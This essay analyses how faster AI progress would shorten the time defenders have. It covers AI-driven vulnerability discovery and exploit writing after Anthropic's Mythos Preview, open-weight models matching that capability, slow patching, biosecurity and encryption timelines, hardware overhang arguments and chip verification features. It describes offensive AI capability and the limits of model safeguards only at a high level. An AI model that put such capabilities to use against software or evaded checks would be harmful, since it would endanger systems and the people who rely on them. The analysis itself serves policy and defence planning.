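A shift that begins after the leader has the capability still shortens the window by the shift's full length, as it would after any warning that has already come. Even when the whole window moves earlier, defenders have older equipment when it opens. If a hospital replaces a tenth of its machines each year, a 6-month shift leaves another 5% of them still waiting for replacement at that point.

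### From Mythos Preview to open weights

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave about 50 organisations access, including Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and the internet company Cloudflare. In June it added about 150 more, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

An attacker has to find a flaw and then write an *exploit*, a program that takes advantage of it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) assesses the two skills separately. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests, most of which measure exploit writing, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

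It is less clear that Mythos was much better at finding flaws. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also provided up to $100 million in free use of Anthropic's models, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had reportedly used several AI scanners before Mythos, which then found only one minor flaw. The security expert Schneier flatly denied in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls Mythos a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

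If older models could already find the flaws, attackers could use those models too, so restricting Mythos did little to keep the flaws secret. In that case, defenders' main advantage was knowing which flaws were real and how serious they were. Epoch AI thinks this advantage may matter in practice because it saves people a lot of checking.

Anthropic said on 22 May that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for a general release. But on 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the safeguards on its public models block most security work, including defensive work, but that vetted professionals can apply for wider access. If such safeguards hold, a general release doesn't end the defenders' head start.

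An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so its maker can no longer restrict its use. By early September the Chinese company Zhipu had released the weights of GLM-5.3. In one set of tests, it wrote working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Anthropic had wanted to give defenders a head start against models with such capabilities. Its report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concluded that these models "have now arrived". By this measure, the head start lasted at most five months.

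The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, became public on 4 November, almost seven months after the Mythos announcement. The Next Web reported that the model scored 81% on a hacking test, up from 33% for its predecessor. It would have scored 90.5% if Moonshot had not removed material about cyberattacks from its training.

Kimi's scores show how much one company's models improved in a single generation. They don't show when open-weight models caught up with Mythos, because Kimi's 81% can't be compared with Mythos without a Mythos score on the same test. Epoch AI's seven-month figure measures how far Mythos was ahead of the trend among leading models, not how far followers lag, so it is a coincidence that Kimi's weights came out about seven months after Mythos.

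The start of the window is also uncertain. The organisations that joined in June had about three months before GLM-5.3. Most hospitals and small companies never had access to Mythos and could benefit only by installing other people's patches.

Criminals may also need time to make use of a new model. Blanco, citing the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, reports that by 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. This is mildly reassuring, but victims may not discover an attack for months and often cannot tell which model the attacker used.

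Five months is therefore a reasonable estimate of the lag in this one case, though the lag has varied. Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about a year behind the best closed ones in 2024 and about three months behind in 2025, but the two estimates used different measures of general ability. If AI progress had been 1.25 times as fast, the five months would have become four. If progress had instead shifted three months earlier, starting just after the April announcement, two months would have remained.

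### What Glasswing's participants fixed

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that participants found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. By October, the count for April to July was at least 129,000 flaws of all severities, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). That figure comes from a survey of only some participants, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

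No comparable total exists for repairs. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that outsiders cannot see which flaws companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and patch in their own software. A few companies have given figures. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. Anthropic had repaired more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems by the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

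The public record is much better for open-source software, which anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scans this software itself and reports the flaws it finds to the maintainers. The table compares Anthropic's figures for May, some of which Openwall (2026) preserved, with those that Anthropic (2026) published in November.

| Open-source software | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
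| Possible flaws that Claude models had found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws that maintainers had received reports of | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported flaws that maintainers had patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched share of reported flaws | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without one rose from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. Maintainers patched roughly 100 flaws a month over this period. At that pace, they would need almost four years to patch the rest, even if Anthropic reported no more.

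Most of the possible flaws had not reached a maintainer. By November, outside security firms had checked only 6,376 of the 37,966 and confirmed 94% of those. Anthropic says in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it is still limited by how many findings people can check. Its new service therefore sends unchecked reports to maintainers who ask for them, so the checking falls to people who are already short of time. In May, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed an average of two weeks to patch a serious one.

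VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher, reporting only 217 flaws fixed by November, 15 of them since early September. As Cornelißen explains, VulnCheck counted entries that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed, whereas the figure of 629 covers flaws for which maintainers had released a patch. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells data about software flaws. Even by the larger count, maintainers had left seven out of eight reported flaws unpatched.

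VulnCheck's stronger criticism is that many of the findings matter little. The maintainers of curl rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being security flaws. Of 442 public flaws that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic, attackers had used only two. If the rest are mostly harmless, slow repairs do little damage. But flaws usually become public once a patch exists, so the figure is weak evidence about the thousands that are still secret and unpatched.

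Secret software flaws may not stay secret as long as they used to. In 2017 the research organisation RAND estimated that outsiders would independently discover about 6% of a typical collection of secret flaws over a year. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that such rediscovery is becoming more common as models improve. Anthropic has until now given maintainers 90 days before publishing a flaw, but it will give them 30 days for serious flaws that it reports from January 2027.

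Anthropic could shorten the deadline with an announcement, but maintainers can't become three times as fast by January. AI can write many of the patches, and companies used an earlier Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks. But AI-written patches can introduce new flaws, as The Hacker News notes, so someone still has to review them.

### From a patch to a repaired machine

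A patch protects nobody until organisations install it. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that organisations took about 55 days to install half of the patches for flaws that attackers were already using. After a year, about 8% of these flaws were still open. The security company Bitsight observed organisations' systems from outside and put the median at 174 days in the same year. The two companies studied different organisations and measured repairs differently, but both medians are far longer than the two weeks a maintainer needs to write the patch.

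Attackers were already getting faster before Mythos. The security company Mandiant estimated that the average time between a patch's release and the first attack on the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018–2019 to five days in 2023.

Some flaws persist for much longer. In December 2021 a severe flaw became public in Log4j, a free component used in a vast number of business programs. Its maintainers released a first patch within days, but many companies didn't know which of their programs contained it. Seven months later, an American government review board concluded that vulnerable copies would remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer.

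Hospitals, factories and utilities are generally the slowest to install patches. A hospital can't restart a scanner while patients are waiting, and it often needs the manufacturer's approval before changing the software. Scanners also outlast the software inside them, so some no longer receive patches. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted about a third of the health service trusts in England, 59 days after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it exploited.

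In a factory that runs day and night, engineers may have to wait for the next planned shutdown to install a patch, and in an oil refinery that can be years away. North American electricity companies have to assess new patches for their most important systems at least every 35 days. They then have another 35 days to install the patches or write a plan to reduce the danger another way, so an operator can comply with the rules for months without installing a patch.

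Anthropic accepts that critical infrastructure can't always meet its shorter deadlines, and promises to agree on a timetable with the vendor in such cases. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* that Anthropic also brought in 11 companies for a programme that gives defenders of industrial control systems access to Claude. This happened in October, six months after Glasswing launched and at least a month after GLM-5.3's release, so the defenders who need the most time were among the last to get this help.

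When AI progress speeds up, organisations that patch quickly have less time to spare, and those that patch slowly are exposed for longer. Suppose the defenders' window is five months, finding a flaw takes one month, writing the patch takes half a month and installing it takes two. The repair is complete after 3.5 months, with 1.5 months to spare. If AI progress is 1.25 times as fast and only finding the flaw speeds up with it, the window shrinks to four months and the repair takes 3.3 months, so the margin falls to 0.7 months. The margin disappears when progress is 1.6 times as fast. A factory that waits twelve months for its annual shutdown to install the patch is exposed for 8.5 months even without a speedup, and for 9.3 months when progress is 1.25 times as fast.

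Organisations can shorten part of this delay. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* recommends installing patches automatically wherever an outage is an acceptable risk, and warns that "delay is now the primary risk". Hospitals often can't accept the risk of an outage that an office usually could. In July 2024 a faulty automatic update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and hospitals in several countries had to postpone treatment. Testing patches prevents such accidents, and people will probably want to continue testing them for machines that keep patients alive.

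### Defences that people have to manufacture or agree on

Biological defences take longer still, because people have to make and distribute physical goods. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help a person with basic technical training to make a biological weapon. Since that warning has already come, a speedup now would only leave less time to prepare these defences.

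The cheapest defence is screening DNA orders. Companies that make DNA can check whether a requested sequence belongs to a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Many suppliers already do this voluntarily, but a criminal needs only one that doesn't. In 2024 the US government told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, starting in April 2025. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace these rules within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025. If that law takes the average 17 months, Parliament and the Council will adopt it around May 2027, and companies will then need time to comply.

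Screening software also needs patches. In 2023 Microsoft researchers began studying whether AI-designed proteins could evade it, and found that some could. They published the result in October 2025, after working with suppliers to improve the software. Most of these changes could be made by updating programs, so AI might speed up this kind of repair, but it would not by itself get an unwilling supplier to start screening.

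Protective equipment depends on factories and warehouses. Early in 2020 American officials estimated that the country would need 3.5 billion high-grade masks in a severe pandemic, but the national stockpile held about 12 million. The manufacturer 3M took until the end of that year to raise its American output to about 95 million a month. At that rate 3M would need about three years to make 3.5 billion. Under its biological security strategy, Britain aims to be resilient to biological threats by 2030. A government that wants a full stockpile by then has to start buying in 2027 unless it can find several suppliers as large as 3M.

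The table gives target dates for vaccines and for encryption that can resist quantum computers.

| Defence | Target | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| New vaccine in a pandemic | Ready 100 days after scientists identify the threat, a goal that the G7 countries endorsed in 2021 | The fastest so far, for Covid-19, took about 11 months |
| Vaccine plants in Africa | 60% of the continent's vaccines made there by 2040 | About 1% when African leaders set the target in 2021 |
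| Quantum-safe encryption in Britain | Plans by 2028, the most important systems by 2031, everything by 2035 | American standards, which Britain recommends, ready since August 2024 |
| Quantum-safe encryption in the EU | High-risk systems by the end of 2030, as many others as feasible by 2035 | Member states should have begun by the end of 2026 |

Even with a suitable design, somebody has to make the vaccine. In December 2022 Moderna agreed to build a plant in England, and it opened the plant 33 months later, in September 2025. Few governments would build one that quickly without a committed manufacturer, and an idle plant loses trained staff. A plant already running can switch to a new vaccine far sooner, so countries have to build this defence well before they need it.

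Encryption has the longest timetable. A large enough quantum computer could break the methods that protect most internet traffic today. Anyone who records an encrypted message now could read it once such a machine exists, so each month of delay exposes another month of messages. The US standards agency NIST began looking for replacements in 2016 and published standards for the first three in August 2024. Browsers have switched quickly, and by October 2025 more than half of the human web traffic Cloudflare handled used quantum-safe methods to agree on keys. But companies have hardly begun to replace the digital certificates that prove a website's identity, and many bank machines and industrial controllers will need new hardware.

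AI may bring the danger forward without improving quantum computers, because better algorithms would let an attacker use a smaller one. In 2019, Craig Gidney of Google and a colleague estimated that breaking a common form of encryption would take 20 million quantum bits. In 2025, Gidney put the number at fewer than one million. People achieved that twentyfold reduction through theory, and AI is now very good at mathematics. If AI progress sped up by a factor of 1.25, the nine years until 2035 would contain more than eleven years of progress at the ordinary rate. Governments chose the 2035 date before they knew that AI would be proving famous conjectures in 2026.

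### A safer end and a dangerous interval

Many security experts expect AI to favour defenders in the long run. Developers can scan their code before releasing it, whereas attackers can study most programs only after release. One patch can also protect every user of a program, while an attacker has to break into each target separately. Computer-checked proofs can rule out some kinds of flaw. Mozilla's results support this view. With Mythos Preview, it found over ten times as many flaws in Firefox as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model, and it fixed all of them.

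Anthropic shares this optimism but warns of new risks in the period when people find flaws quickly but patch them slowly. It expects about two years of much greater pressure on the people who repair software. Epoch AI similarly thinks that if abilities like those of Mythos were widely available, developers would have to patch software much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

Faster AI progress could plausibly shorten this interval for browsers and cloud services by bringing the safer software sooner. Their makers can update them within days, so the interval lasts about as long as developers need to find the flaws and write the patches, and AI can speed up both. A shorter interval is less plausible for a power station whose controllers will stay in service until 2036. If attackers get a dangerous capability six months earlier, and the operator replaces the controllers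 on the same date as before, the interval becomes six months longer.

The long-run advantage is also less certain in biology. Nobody can fix a weakness in the human immune system once and distribute the fix overnight. A vaccine is the closest equivalent, but health workers have to deliver it to billions of people, some of whom will refuse it.

AI developers can give defenders more time by holding back models or, as Moonshot did, by leaving dangerous material out of their training. But that time runs out as soon as any capable developer releases the weights of a model without effective safeguards. GLM-5.3 had already been available for at least two months when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

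## Hardware, from chips to electricity

Even a model that anyone can download needs chips and electricity to run, so what attackers, defenders and researchers can do with it depends on how much hardware exists. People build hardware on calendar time, just as they build vaccine plants. AI keeps advancing when a parliament falls behind, but delays in building chip factories and power lines slow its progress or limit how many people can use it.

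### Lead times at the end of 2026

The table gives lead times, measured from the decision to build or buy something until it works. Epoch AI estimated the lead times for chip factories, and GlobeSt (2026) reports the range for large data centres. The turbine figures come from Penrod's *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* (2026) and S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026). The transformer figures come from Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap* and pv magazine (2026), the power plant figures from Fortune (2026), and the transmission line figures from the Belfer Center.

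| Hardware | Lead time |
|---|---|
| Major upgrade of a chip factory | About 2 years |
| New factory for the most advanced chips | 4–5 years |
| Large data centre | Just over 1 year to 3.6 years |
| Large gas turbine | 3–5 years |
| Large transformer | About 2.5 years on average, up to 4 |
| American power plant, from requesting a grid connection to operating | 5 years (median for those that opened in 2025) |
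| High-voltage transmission upgrade | 7–10 years |

Electricity is now the main obstacle for new American data centres. Companies typically want power within two years, according to Fortune, and a large site may need a gigawatt, enough for 750,000 homes. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, the wait for a connection a tenth that size averages seven years, according to Electrical Contractor. Utilities generally refuse to connect customers they can't supply reliably, so a company may finish a building years before it gets full power.

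Memory is the tightest limit on the chips themselves. In the International Energy Agency report *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, Spencer and Singh (2026) describe a shortage of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need and expect it to last until at least the end of 2027. Until then, memory will probably limit how many AI chips the world can make, while a lack of electricity restricts where companies can switch them on. The electricity shortage will probably last longer, since GE Vernova was already taking reservations in July for gas turbines in 2031, as Martucci (2026) reports in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*.

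### Money and local consent

A company with enough money can shorten some of these times. xAI built Colossus, a data centre with over 100,000 chips, in 122 days, although Epoch AI considered one to two years typical. xAI aims to bring its successor, Colossus 2, to a gigawatt within 12 months, according to Quartz (2026). Companies can also apply for permits before a project's funding is settled and put up several buildings at once. Several companies have the money to do this. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web. The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items.

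But when many companies order the same equipment at once, they all wait longer. The average lead time for a transformer rose from around 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 in 2024, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*. In response, Siemens Energy plans to expand transformer production capacity by 50% by 2030. *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (Patel, 2026) describes how strong demand brought another turbine maker back to the United States. *The IEA Weighs in* notes, however, that manufacturers are wary of adding too much capacity in the short term.

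Some companies avoid the wait for a grid connection by burning gas on site. Spencer and Singh calculate that a site needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its demand to do this reliably. This requires even more of the scarce turbines, so they doubt that on-site generation would be faster on a large scale.

Local opposition slows other projects. On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 US states decided 41 local measures about data centres, by CNBC's count. They sided against data centres in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), and the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents objected to higher utility bills, water use and air pollution. A company that loses a site has to find another and may have to start again in the queue for a grid connection.

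The effect on total construction is probably small so far. Eight days after the vote, Siemens Energy's executives told analysts that the elections were unlikely to slow turbine orders from data centres (Penrod 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*).

### How slow hardware limits a speedup

AI progress depends partly on hardware, so speeding up research alone speeds up progress by a smaller factor. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated in 2025 that the computing power used in the largest training runs was growing 4.5-fold a year. It attributed another factor of 3 a year to better training algorithms and a further factor of 3 to improvements made after training. On these estimates, research contributed a factor of 9 a year, and research and hardware together contributed a factor of about 40.

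Suppose research jumps six months ahead while hardware stays on schedule. Half a year of research improves AI by a factor of 3, the square root of the yearly factor of 9. When research and hardware together improve AI by a factor of 40 a year, a factor of 3 takes about three and a half months, so new capabilities arrive only that much earlier.

Similarly, if research runs 1.25 times as fast, the combined factor rises from about 40 to about 70 a year, which makes AI progress only about 1.15 times as fast. In the earlier example with a 36-month response window, the 30-month response would then be ready more than a month early instead of 1.2 months late. Slow hardware therefore reduces the time that legislators and other slow institutions lose when research speeds up.

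Hardware may limit progress even more than this, because researchers also need chips for their experiments. But these growth rates are from early 2025, and if AI systems have since made research a larger part of progress, hardware limits progress less.

### Fewer copies at first

If faster research brings a capability forward by six months, the world will have fewer chips to run it on when it arrives. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated that computing power for running models grows very roughly 2.5-fold a year. Over six months that is a factor of 1.58, the square root of 2.5, so a model that arrives six months early has 63% of the computing power it would otherwise have had. If companies could have run a million copies of it on the original date, they can run about 630,000 on the earlier one.

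More recent data support the same figure. In October 2026, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI found that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing steadily, the total computing power in use will grow at about the same rate.

Electricity may slow the growth of computing power. Spencer and Singh expect AI-focused data centres to use three times as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025, an increase of about 25% a year. For computing power to grow 2.5-fold a year on that supply, the computation chips do per unit of electricity would have to double every year, and so far it has grown more slowly. If growth in computing power fell to 1.75-fold a year, arriving six months early would mean 24% fewer copies.

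The shortfall is also brief. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that developers make models of a given ability about ten times cheaper to run each year, and that the number of copies they can run grows about 25-fold a year. At that rate, companies can run a million copies about seven weeks after the early arrival. That is still more than four months sooner than without the speedup, so everyone else has less time to prepare for a million copies, even though companies can run fewer on the first day.

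The 37% figure also depends on each copy needing as much computing power as it would have six months later. If researchers made up for the missing chips by designing a smaller model, companies could run more copies than the figure suggests.

### The case for arriving with fewer chips

An *overhang* is unused potential, such as spare computing power, that allows a sudden jump in capability once someone exploits it. On one view, a uniform speedup makes AI safer because capabilities arrive while this overhang is still small. In Bostrom's version of the argument, as *Superintelligence 27* summarises it, having more hardware when AI arrives means that AI improves faster afterwards and people have less time to respond. More hardware also makes it harder to limit how much of it an AI can reach, and gives small projects, which are less likely to be careful, a better chance of competing. With fewer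 chips, the first jump is smaller, and more of the later growth has to wait for factories and power plants.

Christiano made a similar point about money during the dispute over RLHF. He thought it significantly better for the training runs that produce transformative AI to cost $10 billion than $1 billion. A developer that spends $1 billion on such a run may be able to spend ten times as much on the next one soon afterwards, whereas a developer that spends $10 billion has already made that increase.

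Spencer and Singh put leading data-centre companies' planned capital spending for 2026 at $715 billion, so a $10 billion run would take less than 2% of it. The decisive run would now have to cost far more than $10 billion for its cost to limit a sudden jump in the way Christiano had in mind.

Having fewer copies also slows useful work. If AI agents do much of the safety research, 37% fewer copies could mean 37% less of their labour. Defenders need chips to search their software for flaws, and the AI Security Institute needs them to test models properly. When chips are scarce, they tend to go to whoever pays most, which is more often an AI company than a government tester or a volunteer who maintains free software.

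### Investment follows capability

Hardware is partly a triggered process, which starts when an impressive new model attracts investors' money. New AI computing capacity grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, according to Epoch AI. If OpenAI had released both models six months earlier, the surge would probably have started earlier too. This weakens the argument for arriving early, which depends on hardware staying on schedule.

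If investors react at once, the chip shortage lasts only as long as it takes companies to build more. For example, if AI progress jumps ahead by six months now and data centres take two years to build, capabilities that arrive before December 2028 will have fewer chips to run on than they otherwise would. Later capabilities will have about as many as they would have had without the jump, because companies will also have ordered those chips six months earlier. If the new data centres need gas turbines that take five years to get, the shortage could last until the end of 2031.

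Investors probably can't produce another surge like the one in 2023 as quickly. In June 2026 a Siemens Energy executive described the turbine market as "supply-constrained rather than demand-constrained", according to S&P Global, so extra orders mostly lengthen the queue. Companies have also already committed trillions of dollars because they expect models that don't exist yet, so an early success might not lead them to commit much more.

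The larger the AI industry becomes, the longer hardware would take to catch up with a sudden advance in research. When OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of computing power, Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year to lead times. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but it needs a year or more to build a data centre and may eventually have to pay for a new chip factory. The trend at the time pointed to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay it until about 2035.

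### Trading one overhang for another

Reducing one overhang can also increase another. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* treats capability as the combined result of spending, hardware efficiency and software efficiency. It assumes that progress becomes explosive once AI reaches a fixed level of capability. Developers who reach that level by spending more can do so with less efficient software, which leaves more software improvements for AI researchers to find quickly afterwards.

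In one version of the model, developers approach their spending limit three times as fast before the explosive phase, and the peak rate of progress rises from 24 to 52 tenfold improvements a year. Much of the increase occurs because a company with a larger training computer can run more AI researchers on it as soon as training ends. These numbers are illustrative, since several of the model's parameters are arbitrary. If companies would have reached their spending limit before the explosive phase in any case, spending more early on does not change how fast that phase goes.

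A commenter replied that the model underestimates the benefits of raising spending quickly because it holds the spending overhang constant. The commenter said the overhang doubles every couple of years as the world spends more on making AI chips. If so, waiting makes a later jump in spending larger.

Faster research has the opposite effect to higher spending, because it uses up software improvements early and leaves more room to spend. At the 2025 growth rates, reaching a capability six months sooner requires doing so with less than half the computing power. If chip prices stay the same, the training run would cost a little under $5 billion instead of $10 billion. The illustrative model treats this as safer because fewer software improvements remain, but by Christiano's standard it is more dangerous because the developer can scale up further.

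How quickly a developer can exploit the remaining potential probably matters most. A company can install a software improvement on all its chips within days, but may wait five years for a turbine. Money that can only buy new hardware therefore cannot produce a very sudden jump. Existing chips that are busy with other work are more dangerous, because a developer that makes a breakthrough can rent or buy them within months.

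Epoch AI notes that much of the world's AI computing power is not used by the leading AI companies, and that Anthropic's and OpenAI's computing power has been growing faster than the world total. A company with a tenth of the world's chips could still multiply its computing power several times after a breakthrough, even if the world had 37% fewer chips. This weakens the safety argument for arriving early, since slow chip factories would not prevent such a jump.

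### Chips that inspectors can check

Chip security features that could help governments verify a treaty also spread only as fast as new chips are installed, but the industry is growing quickly. If computing capacity grows 2.5-fold in a year, 60% of the capacity at the end of that year is new.

Suppose every new chip has the features from month 24 onwards and a dangerous model becomes possible at month 36. By then, 60% of the world's computing power has the features. If the model becomes possible six months earlier, at month 30, only 37% has them. If AI progress is 1.25 times as fast, the model becomes possible at month 28.8, when 31% has them. A developer trying to avoid inspection would use the older chips, which would make up 63% of the world's computing power after the six-month shift instead of 40%.

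## How fast workers, firms and schools adapt

Even after companies have the chips to run AI, firms must find tasks for it, workers whose jobs disappear must find new ones, and schools must decide what is still worth teaching. Economists know most about how long workers take to adjust, because they have studied one earlier shock in great detail, the surge in Chinese imports that American factories faced after 2000.

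### The China import shock

China's share of the world's manufacturing exports rose from 3.1% in 1991 to 17.6% in 2015, rising fastest after it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) compared 722 local labour markets across the United States. An area was more exposed if more of its people worked in industries where Chinese imports grew quickly, such as furniture.

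A simple comparison could mislead, because furniture imports also rise when Americans want more furniture. The three economists therefore predicted each area's exposure from China's sales of the same goods to eight other rich countries, including Germany and Japan. American demand has little effect on those sales, so they mostly reflect China's growing ability to produce.

They concluded that Chinese competition lowered the share of working-age Americans with a manufacturing job by 1.54 percentage points between 2000 and 2019, just over half of the total decline. Other jobs made up for little of this loss, since 86% of it showed up as a lower overall employment rate. In a related 2016 paper, Daron Acemoglu and colleagues estimated that the competition had eliminated 2 to 2.4 million American jobs by 2011.

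The shock stopped growing around 2010, but manufacturing employment in exposed areas kept falling behind until about 2015, and overall employment rates had not recovered by 2019. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2016) found in *The China shock* that wages stayed depressed for at least a decade after the shock began.

*Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) followed individual workers. In an area with exposure one standard deviation above the average, the extra manufacturing job losses by 2019 equalled about one in seven of the original manufacturing jobs. These areas eventually gained more jobs than they had lost, mainly in health care, schools, shops and restaurants, but all of the net gain came after 2010. Most of the people who took the new jobs were not the workers who had lost manufacturing jobs. Many had been children in 2000 or had come from abroad.

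The two studies differ on whether exposed areas gained or lost residents, but both found that the shock lowered the share of working-age people there who had a job in 2019.

These comparisons show that exposed areas fell behind others, not that the whole country became poorer. Americans also got cheaper goods, and the economists accept that trade with China probably made the country slightly richer overall. AEI's *You Autor Know* says that people have widely misunderstood the research. Not every import shock does lasting damage. Japanese exports surged between 1975 and 1985 without any measurable effect on local employment rates in the United States, perhaps because the areas competing with East Asian exporters then were richer and better educated.

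### Why workers adjust slowly

Among people who had worked in manufacturing in 2000, Autor and colleagues found that the share who later worked in another area was 1.63 percentage points lower for each standard deviation of exposure. Economists had expected people to move to where the jobs were, but more of these workers took other kinds of work nearby, often at lower pay. House prices also fell in exposed areas, which made it harder to sell up and move. AI can find a vacancy in another state within seconds, but a worker may still have to sell a house, and a spouse may need a new job too.

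Some retraining also has a minimum length set by law. In the European Union, a general nurse must train for at least three years and 4,600 hours, half of them with patients. An AI tutor might help a former accountant learn the theory faster, but the required hours on the ward would stay the same until the law changed.

Much of the adjustment therefore happens only as a new generation starts work. Manufacturing shrank in exposed areas mainly because fewer young people entered it, not because existing workers left. An occupation can decline this way relatively painlessly, but only if it declines slowly.

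Suppose people work for 40 years, and a fortieth of an occupation's original staff retire each year. If AI halves the number of jobs over 20 years, retirements account for the whole reduction, so employers need not dismiss anyone, though they also hire nobody. If AI progress is 1.25 times as fast, the same change takes 16 years. Only 40% of the original staff retire in that time, and another 10% lose their jobs. If the change takes 10 years, 25% lose their jobs. Starting the decline six months earlier, at the same pace, does not increase the number of people who lose their jobs.

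A shift does hurt people who have already chosen a career. Someone who began a four-year degree in September 2026 will graduate around June 2030, 42 months from now. By then, AI will have made 48 months of ordinary progress with a six-month shift, or more than 52 months if progress is 1.25 times as fast. She can't graduate earlier to avoid this, and a bad start to a career can reduce earnings for years. Philip Oreopoulos and colleagues found that Canadians who graduated in a recession earned about 9% less at first, and that the gap took around ten years to close.

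### Firms and young workers

Estimates of how many firms use AI range from a quarter to nine tenths, because researchers ask different firms different questions. The broadest survey comes from the US Census Bureau, which asks businesses of every size whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. In September 2023, 3.7% had used it to produce goods or services (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). In November 2025 the Bureau widened the question to cover any business function, so later figures are not comparable with earlier ones.

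*Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (Kent Applied) tracks the new series, and *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) breaks it down by firm size. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (St. Louis Fed, 2026) instead uses payment records from customers of the payments company Ramp. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) gives the exact share from those records and compares it with a survey by the consultancy McKinsey. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

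| What researchers counted | When | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| US businesses, any function, past two weeks | November 2025 | 17.3% |
| The same | Early October 2026 | 24.6% |
| The same, firms with 250 or more staff | October 2026 | 40.7% |
| US businesses in Ramp's records that paid for AI that month | September 2026 | 55.9% |
| Firms in four countries, according to executives | Published February 2026 | 69% |
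| Organisations in 97 countries, according to staff | May–June 2026 | Nearly 90% |

The Census figures are low partly because most businesses are tiny. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 18% of firms used AI around the start of the year, but those firms employed 32% of workers. Staff also use AI without their employer deciding to adopt it. In November 2025, about 41% of individuals reported using generative AI for work (Allen, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, 2026).

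By early 2026, AI had made little difference even in firms that had it. The executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm in three years. Tabarrok reports similar Census answers from the same winter, when 95.7% of businesses said AI had not changed their headcount in the past six months, 2.3% said it had raised it and 2.0% said it had lowered it.

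The executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by an average of 0.7% over the next three years. Retirements could absorb that cut many times over, even if AI progress doubled in speed. But they made these forecasts before Anthropic announced Mythos, and losses can be concentrated even when the average is small. Chinese imports eliminated a small share of American jobs but did lasting harm to particular towns.

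Young people in a few occupations may be in a similar position. In August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford published an analysis of records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. It found that since late 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, relative to less exposed ones. Employment among older workers in the same occupations had not fallen in a similar way. The gap remained when the researchers allowed for changes that affected a whole firm, such as cutbacks after technology companies overhired during the pandemic or as interest rates rose.

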